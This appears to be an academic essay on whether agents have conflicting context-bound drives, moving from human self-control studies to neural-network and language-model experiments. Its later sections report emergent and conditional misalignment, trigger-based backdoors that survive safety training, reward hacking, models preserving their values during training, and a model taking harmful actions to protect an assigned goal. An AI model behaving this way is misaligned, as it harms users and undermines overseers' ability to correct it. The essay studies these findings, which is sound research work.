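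Phone users can easily commit to limits on their own use, and they do so heavily. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some could limit their own future screen time, which substantially reduced their phone use. Others received temporary payments for using social media less, and continued to use it less after the payments stopped. Using a model based on these results, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

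The lasting effect of the payments suggests habit, since a few weeks of lower use made later use less attractive. People's use of limits suggests that they also want to constrain what they will do later, which habit alone would not explain. This does not prove that they are divided, because the undivided person in Gul and Pesendorfer's model would set a limit too. The estimate of 31% also depends on the assumption that people's plans express what they really want. If the plans are overambitious, part of that 31% may be time that people would defend on reflection.

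### Whether more capable people are less divided

If capable agents tend to merge their drives, more capable people should show fewer signs of conflict. *Delay discounting and intelligence*, a 2008 meta-analysis by Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray, is the closest thing to a large test. It combines 24 studies comparing intelligence test scores with how steeply people discounted delayed rewards. More intelligent people tended to discount them less steeply, with an average correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and discounting.

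That is a weak relationship. Squaring the correlation gives 0.05, so differences in intelligence account for about 5% of the variation in discounting. If both traits follow a normal distribution, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people will be the more patient one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The correlation also measures impatience, which differs from division because even a very impatient person keeps to her plans if she discounts exponentially. To learn whether intelligence reduces division, researchers would have to measure how often people reverse their choices as a reward comes near. They would also need to study a wider range of capability than humans have, because even a very intelligent person can't inspect or rewrite her own motives.

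The smoking figures show a much larger difference between education levels. In the 2022 survey, adults without a high school diploma were about as likely to want to quit (64%) as those with a graduate degree (68%), but only 4.0% of the first group had recently succeeded, compared with 16.8% of the second. These estimates are imprecise, and education is a poor measure of the ability to plan or to understand oneself. Graduates also tend to have more money, better insurance and fewer friends who smoke. The gap may have more to do with how hard it is to carry out a decision than with the ability to make a good one.

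In the Würzburg study, participants who scored high on a self-control questionnaire were no better than others at resisting the desires they tried to resist. They had weaker desires and less conflict, and they resisted less often. Hofmann and colleagues also asked 69 outsiders to rate how problematic each type of desire would be for an average person. Participants with high self-control had fewer of the desires the outsiders considered problematic, so they were not merely taking the same temptations less seriously. Wenzel et al. (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, accept these findings and add that people high in self-control are not joyless. In one study they cite, such people ate more unhealthy snacks than others after a task that required self-control.

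A person may have fewer conflicts because she has merged her drives, so that she enjoys a snack when it is worth having and doesn't want one otherwise. Or she may keep her drives as they are and arrange her life so that they rarely conflict, for example by not buying biscuits. The outsiders' ratings fit the second possibility slightly better, because they suggest that people high in self-control encounter different temptations. If so, skill at managing oneself could help internal division persist. A person who never passes the bakery has no conflict to resolve, so her drive toward cake may be just as strong in ten years.

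One could find out by moving such people somewhere their usual arrangements don't work. Those who had merged their drives should cope about as well as before, while those who relied on avoidance should suddenly have many more conflicts. Students who leave home for university or workers who move abroad would provide a natural experiment, although a move also changes much else.

### Habit, changed judgement and mistaken forecasts

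These surveys don't record what a smoker judged best when she lit a cigarette, and that judgment matters to Richard Holton's distinction between akrasia and weakness of will. In his sense, a smoker who is sure she should stop but has never resolved to is akratic without being weak-willed. If she resolves to stop on New Year's Day but decides on 3 January that this is a bad month for it, she may be weak-willed without being akratic, since she now thinks it best to smoke. Asking whether smokers want to quit comes closer to measuring the first case, and asking whether they have tried comes closer to measuring the second.

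A change of judgement can explain a single failed attempt to quit smoking without two lasting drives. The smoker may have learned that withdrawal is worse than she expected and sensibly changed her mind. This explains a fifth failed attempt less well, because by then she knows what withdrawal is like. If she decides against smoking every December and in favour of it every January, the repeated changes are a sign that control is passing between drives. In the Mindanao trial, about 45% of the smokers had tried to stop in the previous year, so many of them already knew that quitting was hard.

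An explanation based on habit requires only one active drive. A person may reach for her phone because it is on the table, without wanting anything from it. This explanation fits the trial results in which a temporary change had lasting effects, as with the payments for using social media less and perhaps the smokers who were still abstaining six months after their contracts ended. If only the contract had been holding back their drive to smoke, most of them should have started again once their money was safe. For these people, the conflict apparently lasted only because the first months of change were hard.

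Unlike the other explanations, naivety, or failing to foresee one's own behaviour, still requires a conflict. A client who underestimates how much she will want to spend still has plans that her later choices overturn. Naivety explains why she doesn't protect those plans properly. It should fade with experience, unless each failure comes with an excuse that makes the next attempt look different.

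The findings hardest to explain without two lasting drives are repeated quit attempts by experienced smokers, and contracts that people break despite understanding the terms and suffering no misfortune. Ordinary desires, locked savings accounts and limits on screen time are all compatible with a single set of preferences. None of the trials followed the same people long enough to show how often they repeat these failed attempts and broken contracts over many years.

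The evidence for defended domains is the weakest. John's clients chose their own penalties, and a drive toward spending could have protected itself by keeping the penalty too small to matter, but simple misjudgement would lead to the same choice. Researchers could compare the two explanations by also asking clients what penalty would keep a stranger in their position saving. Clients who had misjudged the strength of temptation should name the same low figure for the stranger, while a drive protecting its own domain would have no reason to distort that estimate. Ordinary optimism would also lead clients to name a lower penalty for themselves than for the stranger, so better evidence of a defended domain would be a gap that widened when clients learned that the penalty they chose for themselves would be binding.

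## Experiments that train conflicting drives into neural networks

Researchers who study people have to infer their drives from behaviour, because they cannot give someone a new drive and see whether it lasts. They can come closer to doing so with neural networks, because they choose the examples and rewards from which a network learns. They can train one behaviour in one context and a conflicting behaviour in another, continue the training, and check what remains of each.

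### A maze network with two destinations

In an early example, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find cheese in a maze. Reaching the cheese earned a reward and ended the episode. During training the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so a drive toward cheese and a drive toward that corner would have led to almost the same place. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined what the network did when the cheese could be anywhere (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*). In some mazes it went to the cheese, and in others it headed for the corner instead.

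The researchers focused on about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model that used only three distances, including the distance from the decision square to the cheese, predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time, so the network was not choosing at random. The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the outcome even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. If the network were weighing cheese against effort, only the number of steps should matter. Cheese that looked close seems to have activated the drive toward cheese, as one would expect of a context-bound drive.

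Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the location of the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. In other tests, one edit weakened the pull of the cheese, another strengthened the pull of the corner, and both edits together produced both effects. The two drives therefore seem to have partly separate mechanisms.

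The decision squares make this a direct test of conflict, because both destinations are available at once. But the results don't rule out a weighted compromise in which the pulls of the cheese and the corner both fade with distance. To find a missed gain, researchers would need to see the network fail to visit the corner and then finish at the cheese in mazes where it had time to do both. The network also stopped learning when its training ended, so it couldn't have learned to correct such a failure afterward.

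### One learner for each need

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) deliberately gave an artificial agent several drives. The agent moved around a small grid world with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. It had an internal level of each resource, comparable to stores of food or water, and these levels fell slightly with every step. They all started at 0.5, and the agent had to raise them to 5 and keep them there during a single life of 30,000 steps. If it stayed beside one resource, it ran short of the others.

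The researchers compared two designs of equal size. In one, a single network learned from a reward that combined all four needs. In the other, each need had its own network, which saw everything the agent saw but received a reward only for its own need. At each step, every learner gave each possible move a value. The agent added up the values and made the move with the highest total. With just two learners, the calculation might look like this:

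| Move | Value to food learner | Value to water learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| North | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| West | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The agent goes north, although neither learner gives north its highest value. If the agent became very thirsty, the water learner's values would grow and the agent would go west. The learners' values count equally in every situation, so the agent's choices follow a weighted compromise, and only the learning remains divided.

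A learning agent usually has to make random moves at first, or it may never discover anything better than its first habits. The single learner improved as the researchers gave it a longer period of random moves. The agent with four learners needed almost none, and did as well as the best single learners or better. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the learners explore for one another, because when the food learner determines where the agent goes, the water learner learns about places it would not have chosen.

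The second benefit appeared when the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20 halfway through the agent's life. The single learner lost control of the other three levels and didn't clearly recover, while the agent with four learners kept them steady.

Part of this difference may come from how the single learner's reward combined the needs. The formula raises each level's distance from its target to the fourth power, adds the results and takes the square root. Correcting a level that is 1 away from its target earns a reward of 1 if the other levels are on target. If another level is stuck 15 away from its target, the same correction earns only √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002, while in the agent with separate learners it still earns 1. A single learner rewarded with the sum of the four separate rewards would not have this problem, and would more fairly test whether dividing the learning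 makes an agent more robust.

Adding up the learners' values can also make the agent miss rewards. The learners use Q-learning, which estimates the value of a move as if the learner's own preferred moves will follow. Suppose four resources are each one step from a central square, in different directions. Each learner gets a single reward of 1 for reaching its own resource, and a reward loses half its value with each step of delay, the rate that Dulberg and colleagues used. Moving to the food is worth 1 to the food learner and 0.25 to each of the others, whose resources would then be two more steps away, so the total is 1.75. Staying in the centre is worth 0.5 to each learner, because each estimate assumes that the agent will go to that learner's resource next, so the total is 2. The agent therefore stays in the centre forever and collects nothing, although any tour of the four resources would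 benefit every learner.

Dulberg and colleagues' agents avoided this problem and kept their levels close to the targets. But the example shows that drives that interact at every step can still miss a gain if each drive's values are calculated as though it will be in control from the next step on. The teacher makes a similar mistake when she watches television tonight because she expects to grade on every later evening.

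A follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), suggests that the need to adapt to complex, changing environments may explain why people have so often described themselves as having multiple selves. This is a plausible reason for an agent's drives to be separate while it is learning, but a weaker reason for them to stay separate once it knows its environment, since it could learn with four networks and then train one network to replace them.

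Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out that a fixed formula can combine several drives into one reward, so having many drives doesn't by itself prevent an agent from being unified. They think it is harder to combine drives when one of them is a limit, such as keeping risk within a set level while gathering food. Suppose foraging carries a 2% risk of death each day and an animal can accept an average of 1%. Its best policy may be to forage on half of its days, chosen at random. An observer might think hunger and fear were taking turns in control, although the animal was following one consistent policy.

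### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

More recent experiments use language models, which are much more capable than these small networks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further) on a narrow set of examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

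Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three ways a developer might try to prevent misalignment caused by training on bad examples: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and presenting the bad examples as acceptable. Each method could make the models look safe on ordinary questions, but misaligned answers often returned when the question resembled the bad examples. Conditional misalignment is misaligned behaviour that a model shows only when the input resembles the training data that caused it.

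The researchers trained models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They trained at least three models separately on each mixture. They asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and collected 100 answers to each. In some tests they added a coding prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string, although the questions were still not about code.

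| Training data and test | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, with coding prompt | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, with coding prompt | 25.0% | 43.3% |
| Any mixture up to 90%, no coding prompt | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |

Good examples do not seem to have weakened the effect of the bad ones in proportion to their share of the data. Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt by less than three percentage points, and hardly affected its behaviour without the prompt. This looks like an if-else compromise, with one pattern of behaviour for inputs that resemble code and another for everything else. The separation was incomplete, however, since most answers under the coding prompt were still harmless. The averages also hide variation between questions, some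 of which oddly received fewer misaligned answers when the data contained more insecure code.

The cue can be a topic as well as a format. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes: 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness, so the change did not reflect a general loss of honesty.

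Training on good examples afterwards reduced misalignment much more than mixing them in. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, its rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, with most of those answers coming from two of the eight questions. The context-bound behaviour barely survived. The rate was still ten times the rate without the prompt, and the original model's rate was zero, but 0.41% of the 2,400 answers collected is only about ten.

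One likely reason for the difference is that the mixed data kept reinforcing both patterns until training ended, while the later conversations reinforced only one. Ainslie similarly argues that short-sighted drives persist in people because the drives toward rest and work each keep getting rewarded at different times. If this is right, separation by context should last longest where each context continues to reward its own drive.

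### Changing what the bad examples mean

The third method changes the apparent reason for the bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues had found that models stayed well behaved when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same examples and then presented the eight questions as preparation for a class. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never without that framing. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time after the same training, so the effect depends on the model.

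A related technique, inoculation prompting, trains a model on examples of bad behaviour with an instruction that makes the behaviour expected, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In one test, GPT-4.1 learned to write insecure code under an instruction that it was an evil assistant. Afterwards the model gave misaligned answers under several harmless instructions, including one that described it as a truth-seeking AI. These instructions had no such effect on the original model or on models trained to write secure code.

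In another test, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The training also included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When asked for their names in the format of the 90 answers, most of the models trained with this instruction rarely or never gave Hitler's. When the researchers also repeated the instruction, the models gave his name almost every time, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without the instruction. Even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character often produced the Hitler persona, apparently because its wording was similar to the training instruction.

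This result matters for theories of internal division because it shows that the boundary between two contexts can be an accident of wording or format. If two drives had negotiated over which situations each would control, we would expect the boundary to reflect what each could gain, but a drive toward harm has no obvious reason to prefer requests for Python strings.

Training on wrong answers that the model had written itself weakened conditional misalignment in some models. In these tests, models learned to give confidently wrong answers to trivia questions when instructed to. When the instruction was repeated after training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. Training on self-written answers also weakened conditional misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but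 not in Qwen3-32B.

Including written reasoning in the training data had a larger effect on DeepSeek-V3.1. Its misalignment rate under the repeated instruction was 18.4% in an earlier test without reasoning and 3.1% after training on full reasoning. The researchers suggest that the reasoning provides an innocent explanation, such as that the user wants a wrong answer. But this can't account for the whole improvement, because the rate fell to 6.3% when they had the other model reason before answering but deleted its reasoning from the training data.

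### Persistence under realistic training

These experiments were small and artificial, but MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a realistic training process. Their models learned to get high scores by exploiting flaws in how tasks were graded, and the misbehaviour spread to other situations. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-like conversations then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained in agentic tests, where a model has to carry out tasks and not just answer questions.

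This is stronger evidence of persistence than ten answers out of 2,400. The persistence is easy to explain if the safety training didn't cover the contexts in which the misbehaviour survived. Whether a behaviour lasts may depend more on which situations the corrective training includes than on how much of it a model receives.

Some context-bound behaviour can survive more varied training. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave in response to a trigger. The behaviour could persist through further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. This shows that a separation between behaviour with and without the trigger can last, but because the researchers built in the trigger, it doesn't show that such separations often arise by themselves.

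### Accidental cues in ordinary training data

Ordinary training data can create similar separations by accident. Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it on many smaller datasets, each meant to teach a behavior such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) show that models also learn from incidental features of these datasets. When a user asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Something about the form of the question apparently triggered a habit of correcting the user.

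The researchers traced several such habits to their source in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. About 250 examples had taught it to reject questions with a false premise, such as "When did James Watt invent the aeroplane?" It then wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. The researchers reduced this tendency in further training experiments by removing false-premise examples or by adding questions whose premise was true.

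Tülu 3 had another habit, trying to use software it cannot run, that persisted through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to maths problems. In one of its maths datasets, about 65% of the answers called on this software, and 23% of the questions contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets. When the researchers added LaTeX to other maths questions without changing their meaning, the model tried to use the software 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because it made up the software's output and was often wrong.

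Here learning failed to remove a context-bound behaviour that was clearly wasteful. But the behaviour may not involve two conflicting drives, because using software that isn't there produces no outcome that a second drive could favour. It resembles the behaviour of the rats that keep responding after a reward has lost its value, and habit alone would explain it.

### When behaviour leaks between contexts

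Models can also fail to keep two behaviours apart when they should. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) call this context confusion in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They trained four small open models on advice that was good in its own context, such as keeping research data so that others can reproduce a result. They then asked the models about situations where keeping or sharing data would violate someone's privacy, such as an app that stores sensitive information about its users. At most 2.4% of the models' answers were misaligned before training, compared with between 11.9% and 31.2% afterwards.

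The researchers attribute this to similarities in how the models represent the two kinds of question. When training changes a model's representations of questions about research data, its representations of questions about app users shift in the same direction because they started close by. To test this, the researchers altered the training to make the two sets of representations less similar. In most cases this substantially reduced the misalignment, while the models still learned much of the intended advice. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, so shared vocabulary was only part of the cause.

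General safety examples helped little on the privacy task, even when they outnumbered the original training examples by four to one, but adding only 50 examples of good privacy advice brought misalignment back to where it had started. The models also did much better when the researchers included a few examples of good answers in the prompt. A general reminder that the right behaviour depends on context had mixed results.

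Bakman et al. and Murray et al. each reduced a model's overuse of a learned behaviour by adding similar cases where that behaviour was wrong. A model that had learned to keep research data improved after seeing cases where it shouldn't keep data, and a model that had learned to reject false premises improved after seeing true ones. Without such contrasting cases, a behaviour can spread to any context the model represents similarly. This limits how far separate contexts can keep drives apart, because a drive that starts in one context may become active in another where it wasn't trained.

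But a behaviour can spread from one context to another without the two drives merging. When the models gave advice about app users' data, one learned behaviour displaced another in more situations, but the models did not weigh the benefits of keeping data against the users' privacy and settle on a trade-off. The corrected models aren't necessarily divided either. Keeping research data while protecting personal data is a sensible conditional rule, like the surgeon's rule of ignoring her family during an operation.

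### What the models never had to settle

The experiments on language models support the idea that different contexts can activate different learned behaviours, and that training in one context may leave behaviour in another almost unchanged. They provide much less evidence about whether drives can bargain or defend themselves, because most of them collected separate answers to separate prompts. A model that answered one question under the coding prompt and another without it couldn't compare the two answers, so it couldn't detect a conflict between them.

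It is also unclear what the drives in these models could have gained from an agreement. If one drive pushes toward harmful answers and another toward harmless ones, every gain for one may be a loss for the other. Unlike the office worker's drives, which had something to trade, these drives would then fail the test of the missed gain however long the conflict lasted.

These studies also do not give clear signs of defence, since habit or gaps in the retraining could explain why some behaviours survived it. In other research, some models have acted to preserve their existing values during training, which looks more like defence.

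### An experiment with both drives present

A better experiment would give a model two drives that could both gain from an agreement, and a chance to discover that agreement. Researchers could train a language model to manage a household's money and time over many simulated weeks, with a memory of its earlier decisions. Its training examples would favour extra income in office tasks and free time in household tasks, so that, like the office worker, it learned to value an hour at $20 in the first and $60 in the second. The researchers would then offer it unfamiliar ways of earning money and saving time. If it applied the trained prices only when the wording was familiar, it would have learned two habits rather than two drives.

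Next, the model would plan tasks that involved both the office and the household. Some copies would see the records from both settings, and others would see records from only one. If the two prices converged as soon as the model saw both sets of records, the separation between the settings had probably been keeping them apart.

If the prices still differed, the researchers could let the model write a rule to govern its later decisions in both settings, and vary what the rule cost. A common price would save the model $40 at each exchange, as it would the office worker. A one-time charge of $100 for writing the rule should therefore not deter a capable agent that expects fifty exchanges, but a $50 charge for checking the rule at each exchange would exceed the savings. If the model adopted the rule when it was free or cheap but not when checking was expensive, coordination cost would be a good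 explanation for the division.

To test whether the drive toward free time can defend its domain, the researchers could offer the model two rules with the same immediate benefits. One would guarantee a fixed amount of free time, and the other would let the model change that amount later, but only during office tasks. If the drive can defend its domain, the model should accept the first rule and resist the second. The clearest sign would be a model that, during household tasks, gave up both money and free time to undo the second rule. A model acting from habit should resist both rules about equally. A unified agent might also dislike the second rule, but its opinion should be the same during office and household tasks.

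The researchers would need copies of the model that had learned a single price of $40 from the start, because any model might handle complicated rules badly. They would also have to retest the divided copies after further training on unrelated tasks to see whether the division lasted.

The hardest part would be making sure both drives were active at once. As the experiments with Python strings and fishing trips suggest, a small detail of wording could lead the model to treat a combined task as purely an office task. The researchers could check by separately varying the money and the time at stake within the same task. If only the money affected the model's choice, the drive toward free time was probably inactive, and the model's failure to find a bargain would not show whether the two drives could reach one.

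## Conflicting preferences in released language models

If capable agents tend to merge their drives, released language models should become more consistent as they become more capable. Three research groups have looked for such trends and reached different conclusions, largely because each measured a different kind of consistency.

### One utility function for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that larger models had more consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options, so they could measure how often a model chose each event.

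They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each event an average utility μ and a variance σ², as though the model's liking for the event fluctuated between questions. The probability of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If the fall in poverty has an average utility of 2, the kayak has 1, and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%. The fit is good if these numbers also predict choices that the researchers left out when fitting them.

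In larger models, the predictions were more accurate and circular preferences were rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three events formed a cycle, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but the utilities still failed to predict many answers.

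Answers to forced choices could depend on wording, so Mazeika and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with different phrasings, punctuation, option labels and languages. They also asked the questions after long records of software work. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated in every case. The software test is the most relevant to context-bound drives, because a drive that was active only during coding should have changed the answers.

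The order of the options did matter in close cases. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as expressing indifference, and they average over both orders, which turns it into a 50–50 preference. Averaging improved the fit, but the model might instead have incomplete preferences. An indifferent model should switch to the money at $3,100, while a model that can't rank the two options might go on answering "A". The amounts in this example are too far apart to distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences.

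### How a divided agent can pass the test

A utility model can fit a system's choices well even if the drives behind them haven't merged. John and David's pizza committee doesn't rank anchovy against the other toppings, but suppose it has to choose and tosses a coin whenever they disagree. A Thurstonian model can give mushroom an average utility of 0, pepperoni 3 and anchovy 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first two and 10 for anchovy. It then predicts that pepperoni will almost always beat mushroom and that any choice involving anchovy will split about 56 to 44, close to the coin's even split. The model would therefore represent two drives that could both gain from a contract as one agent whose liking for anchovy varies widely.

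Pooling answers from different contexts can hide division in the same way. If researchers asked the office worker half their questions at work and half at home and combined the answers, she would seem to choose the money half the time at any price between $20 and $60. A utility function fitted to these answers would give a single price of about $40 with a lot of noise. Capture would also produce a good fit, because an agent that always serves one drive has a perfectly consistent utility function.

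A good fit is evidence against a large conflict over the events in the questions, at least when they are asked about in this format. It would be better evidence of merger if the same utilities also predicted what a model does in situations where one of the suspected drives is usually inactive.

Two other findings in the same paper suggest where division might remain. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny such a preference when someone asks outright. Its choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum in one to 60 months also closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and hyperbolic curves fitted better in more capable models. On Ainslie's account, this pattern makes people's preferences reverse. But the smaller payment was always immediate, so the test couldn't show whether a model would choose differently if both payments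 were delayed. The models may simply have learned the pattern from human writing.

### Small improvements that lose votes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy, and that coherent values should extend to new cases. They took events from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. If a model prefers an event to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that event to the same alternative. A model that prefers A to B and an improved A to the original, but prefers B to the improved A, has circular preferences like those of Omohundro's driver.

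They checked the quality of these "ladders" and kept 100. They then compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. This gave 3,000 sequences of seven win rates for each model. A sequence passed if the win rate never fell as the event improved. The average pass rate was 59.5%, yet when models compared two versions of the same event directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

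The table shows pass rates for models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning, which means writing out steps before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

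Larger models were not reliably more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much less capable model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models much more coherent but made little difference to two of the others, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

The test is strict because a single fall anywhere in a sequence counts as a failure. If falls are independent and equally likely at each of the six steps, a pass rate of 59.5% means only about an 8% chance of a fall at each. A model can also pass with a flat sequence, even if it is insensitive to how good the event is. Opus 4.6, which had also written the ladders, had the highest score, but its win rates were notably flat, so it may often have given the same answer however good the event was.

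Ajayi and colleagues point out that models usually chose the same option nearly every time, but this is weak evidence that the failures aren't noise, because they set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. At that setting, a model gives its most likely answer each time, so even a very slight leaning looks decisive.

Coherence was lower on religion and personal freedom than on life and species. The paper suggests that this is because models reproduce moral disagreements in their training data. Conflicting drives could produce this pattern. However, the religion result comes from one ladder and the personal freedom result from three.

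### Mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, study errors instead of preferences. They had models attempt each task at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes between attempts. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

A simple case shows what this measures. If a model's code passes a test with probability p, its average squared error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Its error-incoherence is therefore

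p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

When a model's pass rate rises from 50% to 90%, its error-incoherence also rises from 50% to 90%, even though its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Error-incoherence describes the kind of mistakes that remain, not how erratic the model is overall.

In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Task difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question also had more incoherent errors than shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. Their errors were less consistent on the hardest questions, but Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy.

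None of this shows whether a model is divided. The office worker is divided, but she would have no variance if she gave the same answer every time in each place. The animal that forages on randomly chosen days would have a lot of variance, although it isn't divided. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to fail unpredictably than by pursuing a stable wrong goal. If so, this is stronger evidence against capture by a harmful drive than for division, because random errors don't serve any drive.

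The three sets of results are compatible. A larger model could rank very different events more consistently, still make mistakes when an event improves slightly, and make its remaining mistakes less predictably. But none of the studies measured whether more capable models are less likely to trade the same two goods at different rates in different situations, so they don't establish whether models become less divided as they become more capable. The research on intelligence and patience doesn't establish this for people either.

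### Two roles with equal authority

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) told five small and medium-sized language models to play two opposed roles at once, such as buyer and seller or risk-seeker and risk-avoider. They gave the roles equal authority and didn't tell the models how to settle conflicts between them. They tested eight pairs of roles on 20 tasks each and used another language model to classify the answers.

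When asked whether the two roles were compatible, the models acknowledged a conflict 72% of the time. While performing the tasks, they openly stated the conflict in only 22% of answers, mentioned some tension in another 36%, and gave no sign of it in 42%. They followed one role and dropped the other in 45% of answers, compromised in 30%, and dealt with the roles separately in 23%. Even among the compromises, 35% leaned toward one role.

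This resembles Elga and Rayo's puzzle about words ending in "mt", where people have the information but the task doesn't bring it to mind. The comparison is uncertain because the 72% figure comes from just one question for each pair of roles, and because a model that doesn't mention the conflict during a task could still have registered it.

The way the researchers combined the roles strongly affected how the models resolved the conflict. In different versions, the researchers asked for someone who was both a buyer and a seller, assigned the roles in separate sentences, or described the traits of both without naming them. Making the answers under two of these versions match would require reclassifying about 28% of them on average, compared with about 3% for simple paraphrases of one version. The models' overall leaning toward one role or the other changed much less.

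### Harm in defence of an assigned goal

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They gave the model a goal that it could preserve only by doing something harmful, and tested all 252 pairings of 14 goals with 18 harms. They also had it compare the goals by importance and the harms by severity.

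The sum of these separate scores explained about 56% of the variation in how strongly the model favoured harm in conflicts not used for fitting. Letting a goal's effect depend on the harm raised this only to 59%. A more important goal therefore moved the model toward harm by about the same amount whatever the harm was, as one would expect from a weighted compromise.

However, how often the model chose harm depended heavily on how the researchers presented the conflict. Each row of the table covers the same 94 conflicts.

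| Presentation | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Fictional scenario, answer "A" or "B" | 37.5% |
| Fictional scenario, describe the next action | 47.8% |
| Fictional scenario, call a software tool | 73.8% |
| Simulated mailbox, harmful option explained | 45.3% |
| Simulated mailbox, model must work out the option | 25.4% |
| Simulated mailbox, model must also find the facts | 2.8% |

The last figure doesn't mean that the model usually refused. In 84% of those runs, it neither took the harmful action nor declined it.

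The fictional scenario moved the model toward refusal by a roughly constant amount compared with a bare statement of the conflict, and largely preserved the order of the conflicts. The model therefore seems to weigh goals against harms similarly each time, while its threshold for acting harmfully shifts. A fully merged agent shouldn't become more willing to do harm just because it answers with a tool call instead of a sentence. But the list of tools may also have made harmless alternatives less obvious.

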